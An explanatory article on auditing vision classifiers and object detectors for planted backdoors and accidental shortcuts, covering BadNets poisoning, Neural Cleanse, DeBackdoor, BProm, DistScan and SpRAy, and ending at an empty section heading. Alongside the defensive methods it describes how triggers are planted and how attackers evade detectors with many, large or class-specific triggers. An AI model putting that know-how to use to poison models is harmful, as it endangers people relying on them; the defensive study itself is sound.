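# Auditing vision models for backdoors and biases with and without data

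## Backdoors, biases and the auditor's materials

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might identify a road sign or a handwritten digit, or classify a mole as benign or a melanoma. An object detector also marks where each object is in the picture. Developers train these models on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing the rules by hand, and many organisations buy or download the finished model from someone else. An audit examines the finished model for unwanted behaviour before people depend on it.

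An artefact is an unwanted dependence that a model has learned. It is called a backdoor if an attacker planted it, and a shortcut if the model picked it up by accident from its training images. Data-dependent inspection for artefacts needs real images from the task, while model-only inspection uses just the model and whatever an auditor can compute or generate from it. Which method an auditor can use depends mostly on what the supplier hands over.

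### From pixels to scores

A classifier is a stack of layers. The picture enters as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step at layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the incoming list, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's weights and biases (together, the model's parameters), and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs $a_i$ are the layer's activations. After the last hidden layer, $L$, one more multiplication gives a single number per class, the logit:

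$$z = w_{L+1} a_L + b_{L+1}$$

The final layer or layers, which turn activations into logits, are called the head. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small filters across the picture, so the same weights respond to an edge or a patch of colour wherever it appears. The digit classifier in *BadNets* has 16 of these filters in its first layer, each five pixels square, and 32 in its second, followed by two fully connected layers that end in ten logits. Even this small network has about 280,000 parameters, too many to audit by reading them one at a time.

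Training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels of the training pictures as closely as possible. It uses only the pictures and their labels, without the reasons for the labels, so the model can learn to use anything in a picture that helps predict the label.

An object detector has more parts than an image classifier. In Faster R-CNN, the detector that Gu and colleagues used for road signs, one convolutional network processes the whole scene, a second network proposes boxes that might contain something, and a third classifies the contents of each box as a type of sign or as no sign. The output is a list of labelled boxes, so more can go wrong with it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors named TrojAI, describes backdoors that delete, add, move or mislabel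 a box.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues used a set of 8,612 US traffic images to train a detector to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign, and changed the label from stop sign to speed limit. They did not change the network's architecture. The backdoored model scored 89.3% on clean images (images from the task without the trigger), compared with 90.0% for a model trained on unaltered data. It also classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that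 the attack can work outdoors, but not how often it would.

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour of this kind: planted in a model, and dormant until a chosen pattern appears in the input. The pattern, here the yellow square, is the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, define it in a form that amounts to

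$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x+\Delta)=t(y)\}|}{|D|}$$

where $f$ is the model, $D$ a set of images $x$ with true labels $y$, $x+\Delta$ the image with the trigger applied, and $t(y)$ the label the attacker wants. Popovic and colleagues keep images that already belong to the target class in $D$, while some other papers take them out. Near 100% this hardly matters. At the bottom of the scale it does: with ten equally common classes and an accurate model, a sticker that has no effect at all still scores about 10%.

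Besides stickers, attackers can use triggers that recolour the whole picture like a photo filter. Reese and colleagues built some of these, along with triggers that work only at one position and triggers that work only on one class of object, so that the same patch on any other sign has no effect. An attacker with access to the weights can also insert a backdoor by editing them directly, without touching the training data. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign model, retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, and got 74.9% accuracy on clean images but 61.6% with the trigger present. A Swedish model built from a model without a backdoor got 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% with the trigger present.

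### Ink on a mole

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) showed that a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in the European market depended on surgical ink marks, though nobody had planted that dependence. The test used photographs of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without marks in gentian violet, a surgical ink. The model correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% of the same moles with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised the share of benign moles cleared to 97.2%.

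The lesions were the same in each set, so the ink is the likely explanation for the drop. The cause of the dependence is less certain. The study suggests, only as a possibility, that skin markings were common in the training set's melanoma pictures.

A shortcut is a cue that predicted the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. It is also called a spurious correlation or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but relied on the faces of the people asking. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which exists once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Such correlations are easy to find. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, the presence of a ruler correlates with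 melanoma at 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-lesion classifiers, explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. Whether a given model uses the ruler depends partly on whether the ruler is easier to learn than the look of a melanoma.

What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. A model that uses the background to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds is taking a shortcut if the user wants to know about the bird, but a model with identical weights would be using the right feature if the user wanted to know about the habitat.

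Group disparity, the sense of "bias" that concerns fairness, is a difference in a model's error rates between groups of people. Suppose two clinics use the ink-sensitive classifier, and only one of them has mostly patients with dark skin. If only that clinic marked lesions before photographing them, its patients would get far more false alarms, so the shortcut would produce a disparity. If both clinics marked lesions equally often, the shortcut would remain but this disparity would go away. A disparity can also arise without any shortcut, for instance because the developer had too few pictures of melanoma on dark skin.

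The two can coincide. *CAMEO* points out that if doctors photograph one diagnosis more often on lighter skin, a model can treat the healthy skin around the lesion as evidence for that diagnosis. An experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) is designed to measure both at once. It adds four purple dots, resembling a dermatologist's markings, to synthetic pictures of light and dark skin, and records how much the average log-probability of "malignant" changes for each skin type. A change in either group would indicate a response to the dots, and unequal changes would be one way a disparity could arise.

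Backdoors and shortcuts are more alike than the examples of the stop sign and the mole suggest. Poisoning a training set creates a spurious correlation on purpose, and the model learns it the same way it would learn an accidental one. Reese and colleagues also found accidental dependences, which they call natural trojans, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. An auditor who finds a patch that flips a model's answer may therefore have found a real weakness without knowing whether anyone intended it.

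### Why test accuracy misses both

Before accepting a model, a buyer normally measures its accuracy on pictures not used in training. Gu and colleagues assume the buyer rejects any model below a target accuracy, so their attacker has to pass this test. On the digit task, the backdoored models that swapped one digit for another made at most 0.17% more errors on clean images than the honest model, and some made fewer. On images with the trigger, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The accuracy test misses the backdoor because its pictures contain no trigger, and the buyer cannot add one without knowing what it is.

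A shortcut's cue is present in the test set and predicts the label there, because test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. If nine in ten inked lesions in that collection are melanomas, a model that calls every inked lesion a melanoma is right about nine in ten of them without using the lesion at all. At a clinic that inks every lesion, the same model would call them all melanomas. *CAMEO* makes the same point about skin tone and rulers: balanced tests on data from the original source do not reveal these shortcuts, which appear as gaps in performance across skin tones, devices and clinics.

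Ink and rulers appear in ordinary practice, so somebody may eventually notice the errors. Ordinary use is unlikely to expose a backdoor. An effective trigger has to be rare in normal operation so that it doesn't raise suspicion, according to the *TrojAI* programme page of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder.

### What the auditor holds

Access to the model and access to images are separate matters, and an auditor may have much of one and little of the other. The usual terms suggest a single scale from full access to none. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses "white-box" for access to the architecture, weights, training procedure and training data, "black-box" for severely limited access, and "grey-box" for everything in between, such as having the weights without the training data. In all three cases, it assumes that a set of clean images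 is available.

| The auditor holds | Inspection this permits |
|---|---|
| The model and its training set | Data-dependent: search the training images for poisoned samples or misleading cues |
| The weights and some clean images | Data-dependent: search for a trigger using gradients, or map which pixels drive a decision |
| Query access and some clean images | Data-dependent: try out candidate triggers or altered images and compare the answers |
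| A model, or its head, that the auditor can run, and no images | Data-free probing: feed in noise or optimised inputs |
| The weights and some reference models, and no images | Weight analysis: read the parameters without running the model |

Even in the top row, the auditor may not have the data the model was trained on. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that a client cannot trust a supplier to have trained on the dataset it claims to have used. An attacker can supply a clean training set with a backdoored model.

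Popovic and colleagues address the case in the third row, which they consider realistic. A developer has one model from an untrusted supplier, a small set of clean images, and permission to run the model but not to inspect its internals. Their method is a form of trigger inversion, which means it uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that pushes many of those images into the attacker's class.

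*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes an auditor who has no clean, backdoored or substitute images and cannot see weights or gradients, but can send inputs directly to the head and record the logits. In one respect, this requires more access than Popovic and colleagues do, since an ordinary query interface accepts images and does not let users send inputs to the head separately.

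Reference models are models known to be clean or backdoored, which an auditor uses to train or calibrate a detector. Weight analysis relies heavily on them, because a list of parameters looks suspicious only by comparison with other lists. TrojAI could supply them in bulk (its first image round released 1,000 training models), though some later rounds released only one clean and one backdoored example. An auditor without such a supply has to train them. The auditor in *ArcGen* (2025) can only query the model under inspection, but knows the general distribution of its training data and uses this to train clean and backdoored models. This approach needs data to prepare the detector rather than to inspect the model, and many methods described as needing no data from the supplier have a similar requirement.

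### How to score a detector

A backdoor detector gives each model a suspicion score, and the auditor flags every model that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that the auditor flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In medicine, the true positive rate is called sensitivity, and one minus the false positive rate is called specificity.

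AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Its teams spent their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels, and the programme switched to AUC.

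AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are. About half of the 19,264 models in the TrojAI datasets contained one, and the share among models that people buy is presumably far lower. If ten of 1,000 models had a backdoor, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor.

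AUC also doesn't show where to set the threshold, and it can stay high while errors at the threshold in use rise sharply. Ink lowered the melanoma classifier's AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922, since most melanomas still ranked above most moles. But the ink also raised the scores, which increased the false positive rate at the threshold in use from 16% to 54%.

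## Searching for a trigger with clean images

An auditor who has a classifier and some clean images can look for a backdoor without knowing what the trigger looks like. An effective trigger works on almost any picture, and it is usually small so that people do not notice it. A backdoored model therefore has at least one class that it will assign to nearly every picture after the same small change. Trigger inversion searches for such a change, one class at a time. Researchers still build on the version of this search in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) and compare newer methods with it.

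### Finding the smallest patch for each class

Suppose a model sorts road signs into 43 classes, and an auditor wants to know whether one of them is the target of a backdoor. The auditor takes clean images from the other classes and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all of them to the suspected class.

Two arrays describe the patch. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel: at 0 the pixel keeps its original colour, and at 1 it takes the pattern's colour. Applying the patch to an image $x$ gives

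$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a target class $t$, the auditor looks for

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ gives the model's class probabilities, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives $t$ a low probability. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a larger patch is penalized.

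A real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, but letting the mask partly cover a pixel makes the expression smooth. The auditor can then compute its gradient and change the mask and pattern in many small steps that each lower the total a little. Developers train networks the same way, except that here the weights stay fixed and the patch changes. The gradient passes back through every layer, so the auditor needs the weights. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ so that the patch still sends more than 99% of the images to $t$. Running the search with each class in turn as $t$ produces one patch per class.

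If an attacker planted a trigger for class $t$, that trigger already makes the model classify other signs as $t$, so the smallest patch that does this can't be much larger than the trigger. For a class without a backdoor, the patch has to outweigh the features that distinguish all the other signs from that class, which normally takes many more pixels. A gradient search may miss the smallest patch, but the difference in size still shows if the search gets close enough.

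### Deciding that a patch is too small

Neural Cleanse compares the patches with one another using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. Take a model with ten classes whose masks have sizes 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 90, 100, 97, 103 and 18. The median is 99. The distances from it are 4, 3, 1, 11, 6, 9, 1, 2, 4 and 81, and their median is 4. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the last class is then

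$$\frac{|18-99|}{1.4826\times 4}\approx 13.7$$

The auditor flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median. The index uses medians because an outlier has little effect on them. With a mean and standard deviation instead, the mask of size 18 would pull the mean down to 92 and push the standard deviation up to 25, so it would sit only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

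The test is relative, so it can also flag small differences. In this example the cut-off is a mask size of about 87. If the tenth mask had a size of 85, only 14% smaller than the median, the auditor would still flag that class.

Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean a probability of more than 95% that a value is an outlier, but that figure applies to a single class, and the auditor is looking at the smallest of many. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about one in five clean ten-class models would have a class beyond the cut-off by chance, as would more than three in five clean 43-class models. Fewer of the clean models in their experiments did, so mask sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution.

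### How well the search worked

The experiments covered six backdoored models. Four recognised digits, German road signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two were face models that a different research group had backdoored, with triggers covering 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Two of those counterparts are the same network, so the evidence that the method doesn't flag clean models comes from five networks. In the backdoored face model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the right class and 23 classes that had no backdoor.

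The recovered patch sometimes resembles the attacker's trigger. In the four models with a white square, it appeared in the same corner with roughly the same shape. For the road signs, the mask had size 14.7, compared with 16 pixels for the original square. In the two models from the other group, the patch was in a different part of the picture, looked nothing like the trigger, and was far smaller (311 against 3,481 pixels in one of them). That group had designed its triggers to excite particular neurons strongly, and Wang and colleagues think this made the models respond to many other patterns. The search then finds the smallest of these.

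This matters if the auditor wants to repair the model. In one of those two models, the researchers switched off the 30% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to the recovered patch. The patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Brief retraining on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered patch reduced the attacker's trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

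The search time grows with the number of classes. On a single graphics processor, the search took 14.6 seconds per class for the face model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. A faster version took 1.3 hours. It stopped every search early, then finished only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 picked at random to estimate the spread. For the study's largest models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

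The TrojAI programme tested trigger inversion in competitive rounds, where evaluators ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues call inversion computationally intensive but arguably the most successful approach in those rounds, especially in the later phases, when models grew larger and reading the weights directly became less effective. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed inversion for image classifiers and for object detectors. The programme found that moving a technique from one kind of model to another took significant work.

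### What the clean images contribute

The search uses many clean images so that the patch it finds must work generally. With a single image, it would probably find a tiny patch for every class, because small changes tailored to one image can change almost any classifier's prediction. Those changes usually fail on other images. A small patch that works on hundreds of different images is much better evidence of a backdoor, because it can't depend on the details of any one of them.

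Using fewer images makes the search easier for every class, since the patch has fewer pictures to change. The patch for a backdoor's target class is already small, but the patches for the other classes can shrink, so using too few images should narrow the gap between them. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests using half of each test set instead of the training images, and again got an index above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. For the smallest dataset, that meant 325 photographs of 65 people, or about five per person. So the auditor doesn't need the training set, though these tests don't show how few images are enough.

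All of these images came from the same collections as the training data. An auditor might have only pictures from elsewhere, such as signs from another country. A real trigger should still work on many of them, since it overrides the rest of the picture. The comparison with other classes is less reliable. If the model already puts most of the unfamiliar signs into one class, a tiny patch is enough to move the rest there too, and the auditor would flag a class that nobody attacked. Mismatched images would probably cause more false alarms than missed backdoors, but Neural Cleanse did not test this.

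### Backdoors that break the assumptions

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that only a few classes have one, and that it works on pictures of every class. Wang and colleagues also tested the method against attacks that violate these assumptions.

For the road signs, which are 32 pixels square, the anomaly index fell below the threshold once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 classes. When a model has more classes, it usually takes a larger patch to move images into a clean class, so even a large trigger is unusually small by comparison.

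Planting many triggers defeats the outlier test in a different way. Suppose the first four classes in the ten-class example also had triggers with masks of size 18. The five masks of 18 would lower the median to 54 and raise the MAD to 36, and the index of a backdoored class would drop from 13.7 to 0.7. In the experiments, detection on the road signs became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor. The search still recovered every trigger, so a person looking through the patches could notice the triggers that the outlier test missed.

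An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same class. The researchers used nine white squares in different positions as triggers for one road sign, and a single run of the search found only one of them. Finding one is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but a repair based on it leaves the others working. Three rounds of searching and retraining cut the success rate of each trigger to below 5%.

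The assumption that a trigger works on every source class is the easiest to exploit. If a sticker changes the model's prediction only for stop signs, it won't yield a small patch that works on all the other signs, so the target class looks normal. The auditor can instead run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, using labelled images of the source class. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this on one digit model and found the backdoor.

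*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares models from two suppliers instead of comparing classes with one another. The client commissions the same model from both, then uses the same mask and pattern to search for a trigger that makes the two models' internal representations of the same images differ as much as possible. A further check of how the suspect model responds to fine-tuning separates planted triggers from ordinary weaknesses. For models trained on labelled data, the researchers report accuracy 5.4% better than earlier methods. However, the client has to pay for two models, and if both suppliers planted similar backdoors, there might be little difference to find.

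### Searching with queries alone

An auditor who can only send in pictures and read the scores has no gradient to follow. Changing a trigger at random and keeping the change if the attack success rate rises does not work well either, because a slight improvement rarely changes the model's answer on any picture, and the rate stays where it was. DeBackdoor, the query-only method by Popovic and colleagues, replaces the success rate with a smooth version:

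$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of clean images and $\delta(x)$ is the score of the attacker's class on the altered image minus the highest score of any other class. If $\delta(x)$ rises from $-0.6$ to $-0.2$, the model's answer stays the same but cASR goes up, which gives the search a measure of progress. $\lambda$ controls how closely cASR follows the true success rate, and its recommended value is 0.6. If the scores were ordinary probabilities, that value would keep cASR below 0.65, yet the paper reports averages above 0.99, so the implementation presumably scales the scores differently.

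The search starts from a random trigger. At each step it makes a random change, such as a new colour for one pixel or a new position for the patch. It keeps every change that raises cASR and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape local optima. This technique, called simulated annealing, becomes less likely to keep a worse trigger as the search goes on. The auditor runs one search per class and flags the model if the best trigger scores above 95%. The test doesn't rely on comparing classes, so an attacker can't evade it by planting many triggers.

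Popovic and colleagues found that 32 clean images were enough, but the search takes many queries. Running 10,000 steps on 32 images requires at least 320,000 model runs per class, or nearly 14 million for 43 classes. Each class took about a minute or less on the researchers' own hardware, but the search could be impractical if a supplier charges for queries or limits them.

On the 2,000 models of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, DeBackdoor reached an AUC of 1.0 for triggers blended into the whole picture. For patches, it reached 1.0 on three of the four datasets and 0.9 on the fourth, handwritten digits. Some patches in that dataset were large enough to change the digit's shape, and clean models responded to them too. A second set of tests compared DeBackdoor with Neural Cleanse on four datasets. This table gives the lowest and highest share of backdoored models that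 each method caught, with false positive rates of at most 5%.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 75–100% | 100% |
| Patch that works on one source class | 0–23% | 88–100% |
| Colour filter that works on every class | 13–51% | 96–100% |
| Colour filter that works on one source class | 0–28% | 74–100% |

Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for older methods from the paper on FreeEagle, another competing detector, so they did not tune Neural Cleanse for these models themselves. The pattern does fit the design of Neural Cleanse, though, because the method looks for a small mask and a colour filter changes every pixel.

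DeBackdoor also assumes that the auditor knows what family of trigger to look for. Each family (patches, blended patterns, filters, warping) needs a template that defines what the search may change. To find a backdoor triggered by slight warping, the researchers searched over the same kind of warping grid that the attack uses, with grid sizes taken from the attack's paper. They got an AUC of 1.0, while AEVA, an earlier query-only method without such a template, performed close to chance. Some of that advantage comes from knowing the attack. The researchers compare their method to antivirus software because it can miss a new kind of attack until somebody adds a template for it.

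The 95% threshold can also miss backdoored models even when the AUC is perfect. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each picture, clean models averaged between 10% and 16% and backdoored models scored far higher, so the AUC was perfect. But the backdoored models averaged below 95% in four of the six LIRA settings, and 59.3% in one of those, so an auditor using the threshold would have passed some backdoored models as clean.

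Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, query the model without searching for a trigger. Their method, BProm, uses visual prompting, which gives a trained model a new task without changing its weights. The auditor shrinks pictures from an unrelated dataset, surrounds them with a frame of adjustable pixels, and optimises the frame until the model sorts the new pictures as accurately as it can. In a backdoored model, the target class's region borders the regions of all the other classes. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the old classes harder to match to new ones, which lowers accuracy on the new task.

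No fixed accuracy separates clean from backdoored models, so the auditor needs reference models for comparison. Huang and colleagues train ten clean and ten backdoored models on a reserved set of clean images from the original task, fit a frame to each, and train a classifier on their outputs. This took 4.8 hours for one common architecture. With a reserved set one-tenth the size of the test set, the average AUC over eight attacks was 1.000 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.983 on German road signs. With only two reference models, the AUC for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.667.

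BProm's accuracy also depends on the share of training images the attacker poisoned. With blended triggers in 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, its AUC was 1.000. At 5%, the AUC dropped to 0.607, even though the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time. For simple patches, the AUC stayed at 1 even with 0.2% of the images poisoned, so the weakness depends on the type of trigger. BProm also performs poorly on backdoors that send every class to a different target. It produces only a verdict, so the auditor gets no patch to test on images.

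### Object detectors

A backdoor in an object detector can delete or add boxes, so there may be no target class to search for. ODSCAN, a version of trigger inversion for detectors, narrows the search by assuming that the trigger acts locally and turns one class of object into another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect the whole scene by hiding every object, filling the picture with false boxes, or relabelling everything. ODSCAN classified every model as clean. These attacks fall outside its assumptions, and the test comes from the developers of a rival method, so the result is weak evidence of how well ODSCAN detects the attacks it was designed for.

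The rival method, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. A detector first produces a large number of candidate boxes and then discards most of the overlapping ones, in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan uses the candidates from before that step:

1. Run the detector on clean images and collect the candidate boxes with a confidence of at least 0.0005.
2. Count how many candidates belong to each class, and convert the counts to shares.
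3. Compare these shares with the share of each class in the training data, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. Flag the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

The idea is that a detector learns how common each class is, and a backdoor distorts those learned frequencies. For example, an attack that relabels objects as pedestrians would make the model propose too many pedestrians, even in images without the trigger.

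The main experiment used two architectures, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and two datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. Each combination of attack, architecture and dataset had 18 backdoored and 18 clean models. DistScan classified 96.99% of models correctly on average, but the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on those same models, so this figure is optimistic. Its AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. On another 360 models with other attacks and architectures, its AUC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

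These experiments also measured how the kind of clean image affects accuracy. Faster R-CNN classifies the contents of one proposed box at a time, and DistScan works on it when the clean images are crops of single objects, ten per class. On PASCAL VOC, accuracy was 96.3% with such crops and 67.6% with whole scenes from the same dataset, where guessing would give 50%. For YOLOv5, which processes whole scenes, accuracy was higher with scenes (100%) than with crops (88.9%). The same pictures can therefore give an auditor a good or poor result depending on whether they are cropped.

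DistScan is just as sensitive to the confidence cut-off. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the accuracy for Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. An auditor with a single suspect model has no easy way to tell which setting is right. DistScan also needs the class counts of the training data, which a dishonest supplier could misreport.

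## Finding shortcuts with images and human judgement

A trigger has to override everything else in a picture, so a backdoored model responds to it strongly. Shortcuts usually have a weaker effect. For example, a ruler beside a mole adds to the evidence from the mole itself, so pasting a ruler onto every picture might change only some of the model's answers. Trigger inversion can easily miss a cue like this because it looks for a small patch that changes the model's answer on nearly every picture.

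Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, compared a backdoor and a shortcut made with the same 3×3-pixel grey patch on CIFAR-10. To plant the backdoor, they pasted the patch onto 10% of all training images and relabelled those images as airplanes. To plant the shortcut, they pasted it onto 25% of the airplanes and left the labels alone. They then ran a standard backdoor check that looks for training images whose activations are outliers within their class. The check separated backdoored images from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.0), but did barely better than chance on the shortcut (AUC just above 0.5). The backdoored images stood out because they were images of other things, such as frogs and trucks, labelled as airplanes, while the images with the shortcut were ordinary airplanes. The model may also have made little use of the shortcut patch, since it could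 recognise those airplanes without it.

The usual search for shortcuts therefore starts from the model's ordinary predictions. The auditor finds which parts of each image the model used, and a person judges whether it should have used them.

### Which pixels the model used

A heatmap explanation gives every pixel a number for how much it contributed to one prediction on one picture, and shows the numbers as colours. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the class's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Anders and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class's score and shares it out backwards through the network, one layer at a time. One of its rules is

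$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^{+})}\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ has received, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. The term $w_{jk}^{+}$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions. With $\gamma=0$, a neuron with relevance 3 whose two inputs contributed 4 and 2 passes 2 to the first and 1 to the second. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above and distributes it by the same rule, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

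If a skin classifier's heatmap is bright along a ruler, the classifier may be using the ruler as a shortcut. But a heatmap shows only where the relevant pixels are, so bright pixels on the mole itself could reflect its colour, outline or texture. Each picture also has its own heatmap, and an auditor can't look through them all in a dataset of a million pictures.

### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

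Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few groups. The idea is that if a model recognises most garbage trucks by their shape and some by a watermark, the heatmaps for the watermarked pictures will resemble one another and differ from the rest. Anders and colleagues extended an earlier version to work on large collections:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in one class.
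2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, which produces a graph.
3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from this graph (its Laplacian) to give every picture a short list of coordinates. Pictures in the same tightly linked part of the graph get similar coordinates.
4. Cluster the coordinates, repeating this with different numbers of clusters.
5. Score how clearly the clusters separate, and rank the classes by this score.
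6. Have a person look at the pictures and heatmaps in the most isolated clusters of the top-ranked classes, and decide whether each cue is legitimate.

The score in step 5 comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread within clusters, $S^{(w)}$, with the spread between them, $S^{(b)}$:

$$S^{(w)}=\sum_{k}\sum_{x_i\in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top},\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

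Here $x_i$ is a picture's list of coordinates, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the pictures. The score is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. The class's separability score, $\tau$, is the average of this score over the different clusterings.

The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits, using shortcuts they had planted themselves. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's training images and trained a separate model. The score was high for six of the ten models. When the researchers coloured every test image, accuracy dropped below 30% in five of those six, so these models had clearly learned the colour. The model trained with coloured 8s also tended to mistake other coloured digits for 8s, but its score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed that shortcut even though the cue was in the pictures.

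They then applied SpRAy to VGG-16, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The isolated clusters included garbage trucks with the same watermark, cartons with Chinese characters printed across the middle of the picture, and mountain bikes inside a grey border. One cluster in the class "stole" (a kind of shawl) showed stoles on mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequin's head. One in "laptop" showed the same computer-drawn laptop lid with different patterns on it.

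To check the ranking, the researchers judged which classes contained a likely shortcut among the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 picked at random. Within the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had one. In the other two groups it was close to chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had a likely shortcut, so a low score doesn't rule one out. The researchers both ran the method and judged the images, so this check also depends on their view of what a shortcut is.

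The class "swimming trunks" shows why a person has to look at the clusters. The researchers divided the class into 32 clusters using heatmaps over a middle layer of the network instead of over the pixels. The two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male chests, which often appear with swimming trunks. A program that reported only the most distinct cluster would have raised a false alarm and missed this shortcut.

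Anders and colleagues also studied the skin images in ISIC 2019 and the face photographs in Adience, but they did not use SpRAy to discover the cues in either dataset. They say it was already known that colourful sticking plasters appear in ISIC 2019 only beside ordinary moles. Earlier research had used heatmaps to identify some of the biases in Adience, where shirt collars are common in pictures labelled male but rare in those labelled female. The evidence that SpRAy can discover unknown shortcuts in real photographs therefore comes from ImageNet.

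### Suppressing a cue

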